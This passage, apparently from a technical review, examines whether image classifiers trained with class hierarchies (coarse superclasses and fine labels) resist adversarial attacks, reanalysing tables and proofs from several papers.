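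But the search for the noise levels uses each picture's true label, so the choice of which features to keep can itself reveal the label. On clean pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, zeroing some of the features raised accuracy from 34.0% to 83.1%, which makes such a leak likely. Removing features cannot add information about the label, so either the original last layer used the features very poorly or the selection supplied much of the information about the label. A fair probe would have to choose the features without using the label.

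*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022) used a trained estimator to estimate how much information the outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 share with the natural content of the input images. The outputs usually shared less information when the images were attacked, but the paper calls the change relatively insignificant.

None of these experiments tests both coarse-label and fine-label prediction from the same robust features under attack, though the method is simple. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) estimates label information as the entropy of the label minus the classifier's cross-entropy loss, on both clean and attacked inputs. One could apply this to CIFAR-100 by training two probes on the same features, one for the 100 fine labels and one for the 20 superclasses. By the chain rule, subtracting the superclass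 estimate from the fine-label estimate would give the information about the fine label beyond its superclass.

### Three readings of the loss

The simplest explanation for the gap is that robust networks keep coarse information and lose fine information. They may instead lose both, but lose fine information faster. Or the gap may mainly reflect the attacker's goal. The next table applies the same formulas to Ma and colleagues' other robust networks, including those trained on the 25-class subset with five superclasses. "Kept" means the share of the clean value that remains.

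| Label set and training | Coarse part, clean | Kept, fine-label attack | Kept, coarse-label attack | Fine part, clean | Kept, fine-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 2.16 bits | 34% | 15% | 0.95 bits | 18% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 2.04 bits | 42% | 23% | 0.94 bits | 30% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial (L2) | 2.44 bits | 56% | 38% | 1.09 bits | 38% |
| Subset, adversarial | 1.46 bits | 59% | 13% | 0.78 bits | 7% |
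| Subset, TRADES | 1.38 bits | 60% | 21% | 0.72 bits | 16% |

The evidence least supports the idea that robust networks keep coarse information. Even the fine-label attack, which does not target the superclass, removes between 40% and 66% of that information. On CIFAR-100, the attack nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Ma and colleagues overlook this increase when they suggest that such an attack does no more harm at the coarse level than leaving the image unchanged. They reason that a mistake is about as likely to stay in the right superclass either way.

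Adversarial training does not seem to favour coarse information over fine information on clean pictures. The standard CIFAR-100 network's clean predictions carry 2.91 bits of coarse information and 1.31 bits of fine information. The adversarially trained network keeps 74% of the coarse information and 73% of the fine, and TRADES keeps 70% and 72%. The dog-breed results show a large loss of fine information in the features, but no one measured the coarse loss in the same network.

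Under the fine-label attack, both kinds of information fall, and the fine part falls faster. This holds in all five rows and is strongest on the subset, where the adversarially trained network keeps 59% of the coarse part and only 7% of the fine part. When that network gets the superclass right under attack, its choice of class within the superclass is not far from a random guess, which would carry no fine information.

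Most of the apparent advantage of coarse information in these predictions comes from the attacker's aim and disappears when the attacker targets the superclass. The coarse part then keeps 13% to 38% of its clean value, compared with 7% to 38% for the fine part under the fine-label attack. On CIFAR-100 the coarse part does no better than the fine part in any of the three rows, and on the subset it does only slightly better. The coarse-label figures for full CIFAR-100 come from 1,000 pictures, so sampling error alone could move the 15% in the first row to anywhere from about 11% to 18%.

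This comparison may still be unfair to the coarse level. The fine-label attack tries to produce any wrong label, and many of the wrong labels it produces are outside the superclass. An attacker who wanted to destroy only the fine part would target the other classes in the same superclass, trying to make all five equally likely. On iNaturalist-H, targeting species of the same genus caused almost as many errors as ordinary PGD, so such an attack could well push the fine part below the values in the table. Fine information might then turn out to be more fragile than coarse information, but no one has run that attack on CIFAR-100 and counted the predictions by superclass.

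## Does training with the hierarchy make models more robust?

Ordinary adversarial training ignores the label hierarchy. Researchers have tried using it in the network's design, the loss, the training attacks and the order in which the network learns its classes. Most report improvements, but some of these disappear under a stronger attack, and others can be explained entirely by the network's better accuracy on clean pictures.

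### Separate networks for coarse and fine labels

Ma and colleagues divide the task among several networks. A coarse network gives each superclass z a probability, and a separate fine network for each superclass gives probabilities to the classes within it. The system multiplies the two:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Here x is the picture, y is a fine label and z is its superclass. If the coarse network gives "trees" a probability of 0.8 and the tree network gives "oak" 0.6, the system gives "oak" 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It predicts the fine label with the highest product.

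Ma and colleagues train every network separately, using PGD or TRADES. The coarse network trains on all the training pictures with only their superclass labels, so the attacks used in its training are designed to change its superclass prediction. Each fine network trains only on pictures from its own superclass. The table compares this system with a single flat network, and each cell gives the flat network's accuracy first. The attack is the search over every label outside the superclass, with 20 steps per label.

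| Label set and training | Fine accuracy, clean | Coarse accuracy, clean | Coarse accuracy, coarse-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 58.6% → 48.5% | 69.8% → 66.2% | 24.6% → 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% → 46.6% | 67.7% → 62.5% | 30.0% → 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial (L2) | 64.4% → 57.0% | 74.9% → 73.3% | 43.6% → 44.3% |
| Subset, adversarial | 62.0% → 57.5% | 86.1% → 89.2% | 42.2% → 52.3% |
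| Subset, TRADES | 59.3% → 55.4% | 84.2% → 85.0% | 48.0% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 84.3% → 79.8% | 97.5% → 95.6% | 72.0% → 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.7% → 77.8% | 95.7% → 94.5% | 79.8% → 81.2% |

On full CIFAR-100 there is no clear gain. Under the strongest attack in the experiment, which uses 200 steps per label, coarse accuracy rises from 24.0% to 24.4% with adversarial training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant, but 0.4 points on 1,000 pictures is a difference of four pictures. Even if the two systems differed only on those four, all four would favour the same system by chance one time in eight.

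The drop in accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 pictures is much larger. With adversarial training, the divided system's fine accuracy is 10 points lower than the flat network's and its coarse accuracy is less than 4 points lower, so most of the extra errors are between classes in the same superclass. When the flat network gets the superclass right, it gets the fine label right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the divided system. One likely reason is that each fine network has only 2,500 training pictures. The divided system is also about four times as large, with 21 networks of 4.9 million weights each, while the flat network has 25.6 million weights.

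The 10-point gains on the five-superclass subset are too large to be sampling error, but they may not all come from the divided design. The flat network there is a ResNet-50, while the divided system uses smaller ResNet-10s. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, the divided system's gain falls from 7.5 points to 2.1 when the flat network is also a ResNet-10, which scores 77.4%. Ma and colleagues give no result for a flat ResNet-10 on the subset, so the same comparison can't be made there.

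### Adding the superclass to the loss or the training attack

A simpler approach keeps one network and changes its loss. Ma and colleagues add a second term for the superclass:

L = − ln p(y) − ln Σ pᵢ, summed over i in the true superclass

Here p(y) is the probability of the true fine label. If the network gives the true label 0.4 and its only sibling 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.6, or about 1.43. Moving the sibling's 0.2 to a class outside the superclass raises the loss to about 1.83 but leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The training attacks maximise this loss, so the network also trains against superclass errors.

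On CIFAR-10, this loss seems to help against untargeted attacks. Compared with ordinary adversarial training of the same ResNet-10, it raises coarse accuracy from 84.1% to 87.4% under the fine-label attack and from 78.0% to 81.1% under an attack on the combined loss. But under the search over all outside labels, coarse accuracy falls from 77.4% to 22.3%.

A drop from 81% to 22% suggests that training mostly made it harder to find attacks by following the gradient of the combined loss. Small input changes that fool the network still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them, which researchers call gradient masking. Ma and colleagues do not test this explanation, and an error in the experiment is also possible.

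Ma and colleagues also trained on attacks with random targets outside the superclass. On CIFAR-100, this likewise raised coarse accuracy only under the fine-label attack. Under the search with 200 steps per label, the resulting network scores 21.0%, compared with 24.0% for plain adversarial training. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, it scores 39.2% at 20 steps, compared with 43.6% for plain adversarial training.

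Random targets probably make the training attacks too weak. An image of an oak may be easy to push to "broccoli" and nearly impossible to push to "telephone", but random selection is equally likely to pick either. The network's clean fine-label accuracy is 64.7%, compared with 58.6% for plain adversarial training. This fits the explanation, because training against weaker attacks usually lowers clean accuracy less.

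Abreu and colleagues aim their training attacks towards related classes rather than unrelated ones because they want the network to make milder mistakes. For each CIFAR-100 image, they randomly choose one of the five classes closest to the true class in WordNet and run targeted PGD towards it. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label.

Two networks trained against attacks with L2 budgets of 1 and 2.5 made mistakes no milder than those of a network with standard training. The method may work against its aim of making mistakes milder. Training a network to keep labelling an image "oak" after an attack has pushed it towards "maple" should separate the two classes, which would make mild mistakes rarer without preventing severe ones.

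Abreu and colleagues then split each altered picture's label equally between the true class and the target, which should bring related classes together. This helped slightly, but the network still did not match the standard one. They got the best result by following this training with 100 epochs (passes through the training data) of standard training. The resulting network made the mildest mistakes under untargeted attacks with L2 budgets between 1.5 and 2, though the standard network's mistakes were still the mildest on clean pictures.

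The staged network trained for 300 epochs, while the standard and adversarially trained networks it was compared with trained for 200. None of the networks had ordinary adversarial training followed by standard training, so the choice of related targets may not be what helped. The final stage used only unaltered images, which may also have removed much of the staged network's resistance to attack. In that case, its mistakes under attack would be milder but much more frequent.

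### Adding coarse outputs to one network

Alkhouri and colleagues add one output for each coarse group to a network that already has one for each fine label. For CIFAR-10 with three groups, this makes 13 outputs and adds 384 weights to a network of 1.2 million. During training, the outputs for the true fine label and the true group each have a target of 0.5. The network's fine answer is the label with the highest of the ten fine outputs, and its coarse answer is the group with the highest of the three coarse outputs. They train the network on ordinary pictures, with no attacks.

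Their theorem states that, on average, the smallest change that causes a coarse error is at least as large for this network as for one trained without the extra outputs. However, the two networks have different tests for a coarse error. The ordinary network makes one when its predicted fine label falls outside the true group, but for the new network to make one, its coarse output must also be wrong.

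Suppose an attack on a picture of a horse makes the new network answer "truck" on its fine outputs and "animal" on its coarse outputs. The attack has failed under the theorem's definition but succeeded under the look-up rule used in most other experiments, since "truck" is a vehicle. The score therefore describes a system whose user checks both answers, and that user would still need a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

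The proof also has a gap. For a target label t, a change succeeds against the ordinary network if

f_t(x + η) > f_m(x + η) for every other fine label m

Here η is the change to the picture and f gives the network's outputs. For the new network, whose outputs are k, the proof requires the same kind of inequality for k_t and another for the coarse outputs. According to the proof, extra conditions can only reduce the set of successful changes, so the smallest successful change cannot become smaller.

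That argument would work if f and k gave the same fine outputs, but they come from two networks trained separately with different losses, so their decision boundaries can differ. Suppose the ordinary network needs a change of 0.2 for a coarse error. If the new network's fine answer leaves the group at 0.10 and its coarse answer becomes wrong at 0.15 in the same direction, a change of 0.15 fools both, which is less than the ordinary network needs. The proof doesn't rule this out. The argument shows only that, within a single network, fooling two outputs is at least as hard as fooling one of them.

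The experiments still show some improvement. When the CIFAR-10 animals form one group and the vehicles are split into two, the mean L2 change needed to cause a coarse error rises from 0.216 to 0.396. The stricter definition of success must account for some of this, but the change needed to cause any fine error, which doesn't have to be a coarse error, also rises from 0.149 to 0.192.

The fine-label gain does not seem to depend on the meaning of the groups. When the classes are split alphabetically into three groups, the change needed for a fine error rises even more, to 0.207. The gain may come from training with a target of 0.5 instead of 1 for the true label, which discourages very confident predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, two of the four groupings slightly reduced the change needed for a fine error. Even the best CIFAR-10 figure, 0.396, is below the common L2 budget of 0.5, so the extra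 outputs provide limited protection without adversarial training.

### Pulling sibling classes together

Since sibling classes lie closer together in some robust networks, one could try to improve robustness by strengthening this grouping. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* does this in three steps:

- It takes a trained robust network and calculates the correlations between its class weight vectors.
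- It rounds each correlation to +1 or −1, which divides the classes into groups. For CIFAR-10, this gives animals and vehicles.
- It trains a new network from scratch with an added penalty, the squared distance between each picture's representation and the average for its group.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty, at a budget of 8/255. A network's robust accuracy often peaks before training ends, so the table includes both the best saved copy and the last one.

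| Saved copy | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 84.2% → 85.4% | 50.1% → 52.5% | 46.6% → 47.2% |
| Last | 84.3% → 85.5% | 46.5% → 47.8% | 41.9% → 43.2% |

Bai and colleagues emphasise the 1.3-point gain under AutoAttack for the last checkpoint. A user would normally choose the best checkpoint, where the gain is 0.6 points (63 of 10,000 images), a quarter of the gain under PGD. If the two networks' errors were independent, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about 1.4 points. The sampling error is probably smaller than that because both networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, but results also vary between training runs.

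The penalty improves clean accuracy more than it improves accuracy under AutoAttack. In the best copies, accuracy under AutoAttack is 55% of clean accuracy both with and without the penalty. The penalty also raises the clean accuracy of a network with standard training from 92.8% to 93.5%. It therefore seems to make the network a slightly better classifier overall, and as a result the network classifies a few more attacked pictures correctly.

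The penalty helps more with recognising unseen sibling classes. In a test with four CIFAR-100 superclasses, it raised the coarse accuracy of robust networks on unseen classes by 2.3 points for ResNet-18, 2.5 for AlexNet and 4.3 for DenseNet-121. Each test has only 400 pictures, but all three networks improved. These results are for clean pictures, and the accuracies in the table are for fine labels, so neither measures whether the penalty makes the superclass harder to attack.

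### Learning the tree from the top down

Jeanneret and colleagues train one network on progressively finer labels, a method they call CHAT. On iNaturalist-H, the network first learns to separate 3 kingdoms, then 4 phyla, 9 classes, 34 orders, 57 families, 72 genera and finally 1,010 species. At each new level, every label starts with a copy of its parent's weights in the last layer. All species in a genus therefore start with equal scores, and training gradually separates them. Every stage uses adversarial training.

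The network moves down the tree after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of training, so it spends nearly two-thirds of its time on species. When Jeanneret and colleagues made the stages equal in length, accuracy under PGD was 10.5%, compared with 12.2% for the uneven schedule and 11.1% without a curriculum. Mistakes were still milder on average than without a curriculum, at 3.04 instead of 3.25. Early training on broad groups thus makes mistakes milder even when it leaves too little time to learn the species well.

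The table compares networks with and without the curriculum, with settings chosen separately for each. PGD runs for 50 steps, and the AutoAttack variant uses a different target order.

| Budget | Species accuracy, PGD | Average mistake, PGD | Species accuracy, AutoAttack variant | Average mistake, AutoAttack variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.3% → 13.4% | 3.20 → 3.06 | 16.7% → 17.8% | 4.32 → 4.21 |
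| 6/255 | 7.1% → 8.3% | 3.44 → 3.29 | 9.2% → 10.8% | 4.63 → 4.56 |
| 8/255 | 4.3% → 6.1% | 3.71 → 3.49 | 5.0% → 7.1% | 4.92 → 4.76 |

The accuracy gains persist under the AutoAttack variant, whereas most of Bai and colleagues' gain does not. They are also larger than the sampling error for about 42,000 validation pictures. The reduction in severity shrinks under the stronger attack but does not disappear. The number of mistakes falls along with their average severity, so the curriculum isn't lowering the average merely by adding mild mistakes.

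Jeanneret and colleagues report an average gain of 1.85 points in robust accuracy and a reduction of 0.17 in the severity of the average mistake. On the test sets, however, the average accuracy gains were 1.45 points for attacks on close relatives, 1.72 for distant relatives and 1.91 for whole nodes of the tree. The mean of these is only 1.69. The corresponding reductions in severity do average 0.17.

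One possible objection is that the curriculum networks had more attack steps. They used each batch of pictures eight times in a row to update the weights and the perturbation, whereas the networks without a curriculum did so six times. But the search for settings allowed eight repetitions for both, and six worked better without the curriculum. Another experiment gave all networks eight repetitions and the same step size, with these results at a budget of 4/255:

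| Training | Accuracy, clean → PGD | Average mistake, clean → PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 29.6% → 11.1% | 3.25 → 3.25 |
| Curriculum, last layer restarted at each stage | 34.0% → 11.9% | 3.04 → 3.05 |
| Curriculum, weights copied from parents | 34.1% → 12.2% | 2.98 → 3.01 |

Most of the benefit comes from the order of the labels, and copying the parents' weights adds only a little. The curriculum improves clean accuracy by 4.5 points but accuracy under PGD by only 1.1. Accuracy under PGD is 37% of clean accuracy without the curriculum and 36% with it. As with the clustering penalty, the gain in robust accuracy seems to come from better classification.

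TRADES gives a similar result. At a budget of 8/255, the curriculum raises clean accuracy from 19.9% to 29.8% but raises accuracy under PGD only from 4.0% to 4.5%. The average mistake under PGD falls from 3.61 to 3.22. In the networks from the earlier table, whose settings were chosen separately, accuracy under attack did rise slightly as a share of clean accuracy. The largest rise was at 8/255, from 22% to 26%.

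The clearest benefit of the curriculum is therefore that it makes mistakes less severe. The results do not include accuracy at the level of families or orders, so it is unknown whether the curriculum also improves coarse robust accuracy. An improvement is likely because mistakes are fewer and milder, but changes at other levels of the tree could also lower the average severity.

### Class trees in vision-language models

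Dong and colleagues use the hierarchy to fine-tune CLIP. For each ImageNet class, they write a text for every level from the class up to the root of the tree, such as "wolf", "canine", "mammal" and "animal". CLIP turns these texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. No single picture represents all canines, so the method averages the embeddings of pictures in each class, then averages those class averages to represent the parent.

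The embeddings lie in a hyperbolic space, which Dong and colleagues represent as a ball where distances grow without limit towards the edge. A tree fits well in this space because its number of branches also grows quickly with depth. Extra loss terms keep general concepts nearer the centre and specific ones nearer the edge.

During training, the attack alters each image to raise a weighted sum of the classification losses at all levels of the label tree. The weight is 1 at the fine level and falls in equal steps to 1/6 at the top. The network then learns to match the attacked image to the correct text at every level.

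The best earlier method in the comparison is AoS (2025), which uses many altered versions of each picture and text. Averaged over 15 data sets, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 is 42.2% for AoS and 42.7% for Dong and colleagues' method with one tree. When training and attack use the same budget, their method leads by 0.8 points at 2/255 and 3/255 and by 0.7 at 4/255. It also leads with two other network designs. This consistency makes a small real gain plausible. However, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 is again almost the same share of clean accuracy for both methods, at 68% and 69%.

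Using five different trees instead of one raises average accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.3% to 45.4%, compared with 43.9% for AoS. The advantage over AoS is less consistent on chest X-rays, where the one-tree version did worse under PGD on two of three datasets. The method beats TeCoA by a much wider margin, 42.7% to 37.6% under AutoAttack, but the hierarchy may not explain the whole gap, because Dong and colleagues also train one layer of the text encoder, which TeCoA leaves fixed.

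These comparisons are all for fine labels, so the margins over AoS do not show how much more robust the superclass becomes.

*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) uses class trees to improve ordinary accuracy. Its loss adds up class probabilities at each level of the tree and rewards the network for predicting the true class's ancestors as well as the class itself. This improved accuracy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and data set, by 4.66% on average over all 18. The results for the clustering penalty and the curriculum suggest that such a gain could carry over to accuracy under attack, but this would need testing with adversarial training.

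### Coarse labels alone or fine labels merged?

A user who needs only the superclass could train a network on coarse labels, or train it on fine labels and merge its predictions into superclasses. Fine labels give the network more information about each image, while coarse labels let it ignore distinctions the user doesn't need. In adversarial training, coarse labels also direct the training attack at the superclass.

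On clean images, training on either coarse or fine labels can be better. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reports 98.4% accuracy at separating CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles after training on coarse labels, and 99.2% after fine labels. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) tested two coarse classes with four fine classes each and found that fine labels helped only when the training set was small, and that they helped more in networks with more parameters.

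*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares the robustness to attack of networks trained on coarse labels and on fine labels. It begins with a mathematical model in which each picture belongs to one of k clusters, and the clusters are divided into two coarse classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, each √d from the origin, where d is the number of values in a picture. A small two-layer network learns either the two coarse labels or all k cluster labels.

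Li and colleagues prove that standard training on coarse labels leads each unit in the network to respond to the average of all the cluster centres in its coarse class. Such a unit can respond equally to strong evidence for one cluster and weak evidence for many. An attacker can therefore lower the response to an oak by subtracting a little evidence for every kind of tree, including maples and pines that are not in the picture.

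The required change can be worked out for a picture at the centre of a cluster if the two coarse classes have equally many clusters. The unit for the true class starts with a response proportional to d, and the other starts at zero. The attacker moves the picture away from every centre in the true class and towards every centre in the other. A move of length δ lowers one response and raises the other by δ√(kd)/2, so the two are equal when

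δ = √(d/k)

With fine labels, each unit learns a single cluster, and evidence against maples no longer lowers the response to an oak. The midpoint between two cluster centres is √(d/2) away, or about 0.71√d, while the averaged network for ten clusters fails at about 0.32√d. The advantage of fine labels grows with the number of clusters. It also depends on how training works, since Li and colleagues construct a network that gets the fine labels right but is still easy to attack.

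Experiments are consistent with the model. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on either ten fine labels or two coarse ones, then summed the ten-label networks' logits within each coarse class to get coarse predictions. Under L2-bounded PGD attacks, the networks trained on fine labels had higher coarse accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits grouped as odd or even.

The CIFAR-10 groups were the first five classes and the last five, so each contains both animals and vehicles. A network can learn little about such a group beyond the classes in it, as in the model with unrelated clusters. Trees, by contrast, share visible features that a network trained on coarse labels could use. The networks also had standard training. Adversarial training might prevent the averaging because it penalises the weakness that averaging creates.

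*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes other work that reaches the same conclusion, including a hypothesis that coarse labels contribute to vulnerability by producing poorer internal representations. *Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020) instead finds a benefit from adding coarse labels to fine ones. Networks trained on both predicted the fine label more reliably, including under attack. But the coarse labels came with additional pictures, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

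Ilyas and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. Networks normally train on its nine group labels, so their results show how robust coarse-only training can be. Comparing this with fine-label training would also require networks trained on the fine ImageNet labels and then attacked at the level of the nine groups.

Ma and colleagues' divided system allows a rough comparison of coarse and fine labels under adversarial training, because its coarse network learns only superclass labels. On CIFAR-100, the system has 30.0% coarse accuracy when that network is attacked, compared with 24.6% for the flat network trained on fine labels. With TRADES, the divided system has 29.4% and the flat network 30.0%. The systems differ in size, and the divided system's answer also depends on its fine networks, so neither difference can be attributed to the labels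 alone. The divided system's large gains on the five-superclass subset are more favorable to coarse labels. They suggest that the advantage Li and colleagues found for fine labels may not extend to adversarial training with clearly different superclasses.
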